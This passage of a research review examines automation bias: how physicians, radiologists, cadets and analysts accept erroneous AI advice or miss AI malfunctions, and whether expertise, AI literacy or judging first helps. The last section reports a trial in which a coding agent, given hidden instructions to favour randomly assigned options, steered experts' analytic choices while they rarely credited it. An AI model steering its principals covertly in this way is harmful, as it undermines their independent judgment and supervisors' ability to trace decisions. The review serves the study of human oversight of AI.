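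Experts are also more likely to follow wrong advice on hard cases, where they are less sure of the answer and the computer's opinion can decide it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, describes a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. The skilled mammogram readers did worse with the computer's help on cancers that at least half of their colleagues had missed. The brain-scan experiment used spots that both beginners and neuroradiologists had usually dismissed when working on their own.

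The evidence that experience protects against explicit errors is modest but fairly consistent, and the brain-scan study, despite its size, provides the cleanest part of it. The evidence that silent errors harm the best readers most comes from six people in a reanalysis of old data, and much of it could be due to chance. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need to measure each reader's skill on one set of images, then test the same readers on another set with both false marks and missed lesions at several levels of difficulty. Expertise has been shown to help when a senior radiologist checks what the AI has flagged, but hospitals have much less evidence that they can rely on the same radiologist to catch what the AI has missed.

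## Physicians using an AI system that has stopped working

The radiologists and pathologists dealt with wrong suggestions one at a time. Hospitals also rely on doctors to notice when an AI system has become unreliable overall. A physician can reject a wrong answer without changing their opinion of the system, and one error proves little about a system that is expected to make occasional mistakes. To notice a malfunction, the physician has to track errors across many cases and recognise that they have become more common.

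A medical AI system can get worse even if nobody changes it, a problem engineers call drift. According to *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a model's predictions can fail when a disease becomes more or less common, treatment guidelines change, or a laboratory switches to new hardware. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model, used across the US Veterans Health Administration, that produced more false positives over time.

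### What disagreement can reveal

Physicians often don't learn straight away whether the AI was right, but they can notice how often it disagrees with them. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis, and suppose that the physician is right in a share h of cases, the AI is right in a share a, and their errors are unrelated. The share of cases on which they disagree is then

a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)

The table shows how many disagreements to expect in ten cases.

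| Physician's own accuracy | AI 90% accurate | AI 60% accurate | AI 50% accurate | AI 0% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5 | 9.5 |

Domain expertise should help people notice when an AI system malfunctions, provided they keep track, at least roughly, of how often they disagree with it. The more accurate a physician is, the more sharply disagreements rise when the AI gets worse. Someone who is guessing disagrees with the AI half the time regardless of its accuracy, so they can't learn anything about it from how often they disagree.

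Even a good physician needs more than a handful of cases to notice that an AI has become less accurate. A physician who is right 75% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on five or more cases out of ten about 15% of the time, just by chance. A fall in the AI's accuracy to 60% is therefore easy to miss over ten cases. A fall to 0% should be obvious, because the physician would then disagree on seven or eight cases out of ten, and a 90% accurate AI would produce seven or more disagreements only about 1% of the time.

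### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice such a fall. The 48 participants listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal (a murmur or similar noise). They also saw the patient's age group and sex, two pictures of the sound and an AI system's classification.

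The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In fact, they had set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the pictures and sounds also came from different recordings, which was a further sign of trouble. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

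Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected its answer 58.3% of the time and gave the same wrong answer the other 41.7%. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI.

Few participants noticed that the system had changed. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The higher figure may be an overestimate, because asking about changes suggests that there were some. The two researchers who classified the written answers initially agreed only moderately, so the exact counts depend partly on judgement. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were still neutral about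 the system in the last block, when it was getting everything wrong.

The AI's wrong advice is the most likely reason that final accuracy fell over the 40 recordings. Tiredness or harder recordings in the later blocks could also explain a decline, but half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly from block to block. Even the mismatched pictures did not significantly reduce it.

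Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Physicians working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than physicians alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard because they did not beat the 90% they would have scored by copying every AI answer. In the other three blocks, they corrected many of the AI's errors and did better than it, but they did worse than physicians working without it, so switching the AI off would have improved results.

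### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The 24 participants who classified each sound first were using cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that interrupt quick, automatic decisions and make people think as they decide. Medicine already used such techniques, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They reasoned that people usually follow a general rule about whether to trust the system rather than examining each suggestion. A person who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the suggestion, and may look harder at the evidence when the two differ.

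Their own experiment supported this. They asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals and pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The forcing techniques made some participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, made others wait 30 seconds for it, and showed it to others only if they clicked a button. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. The figure was 8% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and 27% for people given a forcing technique. The techniques prevented nearly half of the drop in accuracy, and their results did not differ significantly from one another.

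Requiring participants to judge the heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not make them more accurate overall. In the last block, they scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A simple t-test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.09 for that gap, so the evidence that the requirement reduced accuracy is weak. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better, which makes a substantial benefit in that block unlikely.

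One reason may be that forcing reveals a disagreement without revealing who is wrong. Using the same symbols as before, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is

a × (1 − h) / [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

When a physician who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, as the researchers had claimed, the AI is right in 89% of cases. Deferring to the AI was therefore sensible given what participants had been told. Once the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, it is right in only a third of disagreements. The physician should then usually keep their own answer in later disagreements, but has to notice the drop to know this.

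Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar, that the claim of 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI fell significantly only in the fourth. This order is weak evidence for the explanation, because trust ratings varied much more from person to person than confidence ratings did, and a drop in a noisier measure takes longer to reach significance.

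Other experiments on having people make a judgment before seeing AI advice have had mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios, six of them with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer compared with those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the two groups did not differ significantly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI advice.

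The trainee teachers had to choose a reason as well as a teaching plan, and the written scenario contained the evidence for that reason. People who have stated a reason may find it easier to see what is wrong with the AI's answer. The heart-sound participants recorded only "normal" or "abnormal" and how sure they were, which gave them little basis for disputing the AI's answer. This difference might explain the different results, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of first answer.

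When the AI works well, it seems to matter less whether the physician or the AI goes first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, which was not a significant difference. The average with conventional resources was 75%. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI, and the researchers saw signs that these answers influenced its analysis, which was meant to be independent. An AI that repeated the physician's conclusions would hide disagreements that might reveal a malfunction.

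Judging first also seems to take little extra time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to cases lasting over ten minutes, which was not a significant difference. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that it did not slow down 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. A stronger objection than the extra time is that judging first may not work when physicians most need it.

### Students, residents and senior doctors

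Only 11 of the 48 participants in the heart-sound study were experienced physicians, although the study describes its participants as physicians. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students. Schlicker and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for years of experience and for participants' self-rated skill at interpreting heart sounds. Their conclusions stayed the same, and they report that experience did not affect the results.

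The students alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the decline, but this is a weak test of whether seniority protects against it. Eleven people are too few to reveal a moderate advantage, and only six participants of any rank mentioned the malfunction unprompted. "Experienced" also covered doctors from many specialties, and only 11% of the sample were cardiologists. A senior anaesthetist may be no better than a final-year student at recognising a faint murmur. The disagreement table implies that accuracy on the task itself should help, rather than seniority in general.

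### Patients with the wrong label

A physician could in principle have caught every wrong answer about the heart sounds by ear, but with some malfunctions, nobody can recognise any single output as wrong. If an AI predicts that a patient will respond poorly to a drug and the patient recovers, the prediction may still have been reasonable. Only results from many patients can show that the system's predictions are worthless.

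In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested physicians on this kind of failure. In their first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13.1 years' experience imagined treating an invented illness, Lyndsay syndrome, with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered before seeing the next one.

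The labels meant nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = recovery rate with treatment − recovery rate without treatment = 70 − 20 = 50

The physicians' ratings averaged 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. They had treated 89% of the first group and 56% of the second, although the drug helped both equally. At those rates, each physician would see about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients labelled less sensitive.

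In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. They did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug did nothing.

### How following a label biases the evidence

A physician who follows the labels sees different evidence for the two groups, which can make the labels look right. The table shows what a typical physician saw among the 30 patients in each group, based on the average treatment rates and the recovery rates that the researchers had set.

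| | Drug works, "high" | Drug works, "low" | Useless drug, "high" | Useless drug, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating given | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug worked, a physician who counted recoveries would find 19 among the "high" patients and 14 among the "low" ones. The AI would seem right, even though the gap came from the physician's own choices about whom to treat. When the drug was useless, the two groups had the same number of recoveries, but the physician saw about twice as many treated patients recover in the "high" group, and such successes are easy to remember.

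Physicians who follow the labels also leave too few patients untreated for a fair comparison. *When Success Is Not Enough* explains that judging a treatment requires knowing how often patients recover without it. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three "high" patients untreated. Even though the true recovery rate without treatment is 20%, there is about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none of the three recovers.

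Physicians seem to have largely ignored the untreated patients anyway. Their ratings for the "high" group were almost the same in the two experiments, close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have taken "effectiveness" to mean this percentage, in which case their high ratings for the useless drug were partly a misunderstanding. But that would not explain the gap of about 20 points between the groups, since treated patients recovered equally often in both.

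Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low" patients also rated it higher for those patients. The correlation was 0.40 when the drug worked and 0.57 when it did not. The correlation alone does not show which came first, because a physician who is impressed by a drug will also prescribe it more.

### Physicians and lay people

An earlier study gives better evidence about cause. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave a similar task to 99 internet users and a version with a useless drug to 170 psychology students. They randomly gave participants a tight or a generous budget. People with a tight budget treated fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive and then rated the drug lower for those patients. A statistical analysis attributed the lower ratings to the reduced treatment.

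The label also affected beliefs directly. When the drug worked and the budget was generous, the internet users treated both groups at similar rates, so they saw much the same evidence about each. They still rated the drug more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

The physicians therefore made the same kinds of mistake as lay people. No experiment tested both groups together, so it is harder to establish whether they made them to the same degree. Unlike the physicians, the lay people had budgets to manage and were not told that the labels came from an AI. If anything, the physicians followed the labels more closely than the internet users with generous budgets did, but that could be because the physicians were told about the AI.

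Physicians could use almost none of their medical knowledge in either study. The disease and the drug do not exist, and the physicians saw no symptoms, test results or histories. An oncologist who hears that a patient will not respond to a real drug can ask what marker the prediction relies on and whether it makes biological sense, but an oncologist knows no more about Lyndsay syndrome than anyone else. Like the Task Battery with its wandering pointers, the studies mostly remove the advantage that expertise is supposed to give. They test how well physicians learn from a run of outcomes, which medical training may or may not improve.

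Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could also have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these physicians that the AI was untested. This defence works better for their first few decisions than for their final ratings, when they had seen 60 outcomes and were asked how well the drug had worked. A weakness of the sample is that the physicians were anonymous members of an online survey panel who reported their own profession.

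### Malfunctions in a working hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The systems used fixed rules, not AI models trained on data, to remind doctors to order tests or drugs, but doctors had the same opportunity to use what they knew to notice that something had changed.

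Two malfunctions produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the problem immediately. The other malfunction caused the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin for heart patients already taking such a drug. Users reported it almost as quickly, but engineers needed several weeks to find the cause.

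In the other two malfunctions, alerts failed to appear. One alert was supposed to recommend a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The drug's internal code changed in November 2009, and the alert stopped working for patients who started the drug after that. It kept working for existing patients, so the number of alerts fell only gradually. An investigator discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system. The second alert, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, failed for 850 days, apparently because someone had edited the wrong rule. The researchers estimated that about 177,000 of these alerts failed to appear, though many would have been repeats for the same child.

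Doctors could easily recognise the surplus alerts because they knew that a baby boy does not need a mammogram. They also knew that amiodarone can harm the thyroid, but nothing on the screen reminded them. Some may have ordered the tests anyway, in which case their patients were unaffected and the doctors had no reason to notice that the alert was missing. Others may have noticed but not said so. The investigators found that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders did not.

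After the amiodarone discovery, Wright and colleagues used the hospital's logs to plot how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared over time, and the gap in the lead-test reminders was immediately obvious. No individual doctor could see this evidence. A doctor who sees a few two-year-olds a week would have had to notice that a reminder had stopped appearing, when it had only ever appeared for some of them.

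## Whether knowing about AI helps people reject its errors

The doctors in Boston knew enough medicine to see that a baby boy needs no mammogram, but probably few of them knew that a changed drug code could stop an alert from appearing. AI literacy, or general knowledge of how AI systems work and go wrong, might fill that gap. In the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, domain expertise such as medical knowledge raises r, the chance that a person who checks will recognise an error. AI literacy should mainly help people estimate p, the chance that the output is wrong, more accurately, so that they check when they should.

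### Nine countries and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

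Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

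Each participant also got a score between 0 and 1 for AI background:

AI background = 2/5 × familiarity + 2/5 × experience + 1/5 × knowledge

Familiarity meant how much people had heard or read about AI. Experience covered programming and using applications they recognised as AI. Knowledge was measured with two quiz questions, and only 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right. The index therefore measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

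The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction, but the evidence for the fall is weaker than it looks in the table. In the fitted model, a background score of x adds 1.289x − 1.547x² to the log odds of switching. This expression peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% also seems to be the model's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The unadjusted averages peaked at a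 lower score, near the average of 0.23, so the position of the peak is also uncertain.

Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%. A person who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from an algorithm that has "undergone extensive testing", and someone who refuses may just be stubborn. Skill at the task did reduce switching. Participants with no correct practice answers switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

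A smaller analysis in the appendix addresses the question more directly by looking at changes of mind that either corrected an error or created one. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, corrections made up about half of these changes for those with low AI background and nearly 70% for those with high AI background. People who knew more about AI, or had used it more, were apparently better at choosing when to follow it. But the study didn't assign people their AI background, so those with more of it may also have been more attentive or better educated.

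### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

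Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public did. They switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for sex, age, practice score, attitudes to AI and other factors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. Only about half the trials can have had correct advice, so 45% of all trials would be about 90% of the trials with correct advice. The figure seems to be this high because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A person who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept their answer apparently counted as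 rejecting it.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that half the advice was correct and that people's first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
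| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice (estimate) | about 30 (6%) | about 300 (19%) |

By this estimate, both groups still rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, though the difference was small for the cadets. The cadets made both errors less often than the other group, whereas Kahn and colleagues found no difference between the groups in rejecting correct advice. These estimates could be far off, because the timed rounds were harder than practice.

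The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Age is an unlikely explanation, since both groups averaged 22 or 23. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they scored 0.41 on AI background compared with 0.25 for the public. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for it. This suggests that knowledge of AI did not protect the cadets, but the evidence is not decisive, because the researchers tested for a straight-line relationship and the earlier survey had found a curve. A two-question quiz and a list of applications also reveal little about what a cadet learned in class.

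The gap between the cadets and the public seems at least as likely to come from selection and motivation as from knowledge of AI. The public scored barely above chance in practice rounds with no time limit, which suggests that many had not understood the task or were not trying. The cadets had won places at a selective academy, and 59% had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and the volunteers may have been more conscientious than the rest. They earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, however well they did, but future officers may take a military task more seriously than the public does. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained, although five rounds give only a crude measure of effort or ability.

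The cadets switched more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but it could equally be because the cadets read the screen more carefully. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people first-hand experience of AI mistakes.

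### Clinicians who had used such tools before

People can use AI tools for years without learning how they work, and that experience might protect them from the tools' errors even though a high quiz score does not. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared 78 US clinicians who said they had used a clinical decision-support tool (software that helps with diagnosis or treatment) with 181 who said they never had.

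The study's main purpose was to test selective prediction, in which an AI system shows only the predictions it is likely to get right and leaves the other decisions to the person. Developers have usually assumed that people make those other decisions as they would without any AI.

The clinicians read case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, or severe trouble breathing, and chose treatments. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Everyone did three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the misleading predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could identify misleading predictions far more reliably than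 a real system could.

The table gives treatment decisions for the conditions the AI usually got wrong. A missed treatment is a failure to treat a condition the patient had.

| | New to such tools | Had used them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 64% | 61% |
| Accuracy with misleading predictions shown | 52% | 52% |
| Accuracy with those predictions withheld | 55% | 61% |
| Missed treatments without AI | 30% | 35% |
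| Missed treatments with misleading predictions shown | 43% | 38% |
| Missed treatments with those predictions withheld | 43% | 37% |

Previous use of AI tools gave clinicians no clear protection against misleading predictions, which lowered accuracy by 12 points among those new to the tools and by 9 points among those who had used them. Both groups scored 52% with the misleading predictions. The 3-point difference is small and comes entirely from their scores without AI, each of which has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

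The groups differed more when the AI withheld its predictions. Clinicians who had used such tools recovered 9 points of accuracy, returning to their unaided level, while those new to them recovered only 3. The newcomers also still missed treatments 13 points more often than they had without AI, compared with 2 points for the others. Many may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, much as readers of mammograms may have taken an unmarked film to mean that there was no cancer. Yet all of them had been required to confirm that a deferral meant the patient "may or may not" have it, so they seem not to have applied a rule they knew, like the airline pilots with the fire warning.

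Jabbour and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not test them for statistical significance. They also note that the clinicians who had used the tools were older, more often men and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Professional role probably does not explain the better recovery, because physicians as a whole recovered only 2 points when the AI withheld its predictions, compared with 13 for the other clinicians. Age or some other difference might still explain it.

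"Used them" is also a broad category. Decision-support tools include both AI and fixed-rule reminders like those in Boston, and about a third of the users consulted them only rarely. Nobody had used the study's system before. The survey also didn't ask whether people had seen their tools fail, although seeing an aid's errors in training made AutoCAMS operators check more.

### Twenty hours of AI training

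Studying people who have taken a course in AI literacy is a more direct test than using a background score. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

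The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations without errors. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from marked the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

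| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 points for reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the averages cover all six and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gaps on the flawed cases would be about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

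The trial shows that AI errors can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Physicians without it might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. The size of the harm is also uncertain because the trial, like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, had no unaided group for comparison.

Studies of shorter lessons report different but compatible results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint that it cites, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, reports that a lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong answers. Both can be true because students can become more deliberate about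 when and how they use a chatbot without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Physicians can learn from general training that language models sometimes give fluent, wrong diagnoses, but not whether the diagnosis in front of them is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to supply that information. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The case ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

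The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In terms of the checking formula, the traffic light gave them a value of p for each case, whereas their training had given them only a rough average. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The traffic light is also an automated aid, and physicians who learn to check only when it is red could miss a mistake that all the models make, because the light would stay green.

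### Knowing about AI and judging one's own answers

AI literacy could even make people check less, if it makes them more confident in the answers they produce with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools, and estimate how many they had got right. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a reference population that took the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

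People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less precise in their estimates. A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings. These results are hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's theory that overconfidence fades as people learn more. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, also disappeared when people used AI.

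The study measured how well people judged their scores, not how many wrong AI answers they accepted, so it does not show that AI-literate people reject fewer errors. The correlation may also partly reflect how researchers measure literacy. Literacy questionnaires usually ask people to rate their own understanding, and people who overrate their understanding may also overestimate their test scores. This is less of a problem in the aircraft survey, which included a factual quiz, though the quiz counted for only a fifth of the index.

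Overestimating their scores could still lead people to miss errors, because those who believe that nearly all their answers are right have little reason to check them. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article about the study from the Finnish research institute HIIT, warns against stopping after one prompt. A second prompt, or a few minutes with pencil and paper, would at least have given participants something to compare with the AI's first answer.

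## Professional analysts and reviewers working with AI output

Most of the experiments so far gave people one computer answer at a time to accept or reject. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself, produces finished work instead. Reviewers have to find both the mistakes in that work and the choices the agent made while producing it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

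*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. According to Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the rest of the work.

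Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board would expand the programme if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) and a Chinese news article, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), describe four decisions that the analysts had to make to reach a recommendation.

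| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes after joining, set against changes on other farms | Direct comparison, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Those in the programme | All the cooperative's members |
| How to weight farms | All equally | Larger farms more heavily |

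Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to decide whether the programme passed the board's test. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, falsify no data and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

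The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time by chance, so the share of decisions that the agent settled is lower than 86%. If analysts followed the agent on a share f of decisions and chose independently of it on the rest, then

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

This is consistent with the 72-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues reported. Analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

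The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mainly through the technical choices that led up to it.

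Neither option was wrong in any of the four decisions, so the trial measured deference to the agent rather than missed errors. An analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting a well-argued suggestion. A persuasive colleague might have had the same effect, but the trial had no such comparison because all 50 analysts worked with the agent. It also did not test whether they would have accepted equally fluent arguments for a wrong method.

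When asked to justify their decisions, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Their explanations would have been little help to a supervisor trying to find out which choices came from it.

KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This left room to adjust the plan to early results, but it could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points.

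### How much fifty people can show about expertise

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report on the trial, states that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed a real difference.

Suppose that the analysts divide evenly into a more and a less experienced half, each making 100 of the 200 decisions. If every decision were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves would be

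1.96 × √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 0.10

However, decisions by the same person are not independent. In the extreme case, if each analyst either always or never sided with the agent, each half would in effect supply only 25 observations and the margin would grow to 19 points. The trial could therefore easily miss a 10-point difference, such as 81% among the more experienced analysts and 91% among the others.

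Self-rated expertise is even harder to test because 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元. That leaves about five people to compare with the other 45. By the same calculation, the margin of error for that comparison is 16 to 32 points.

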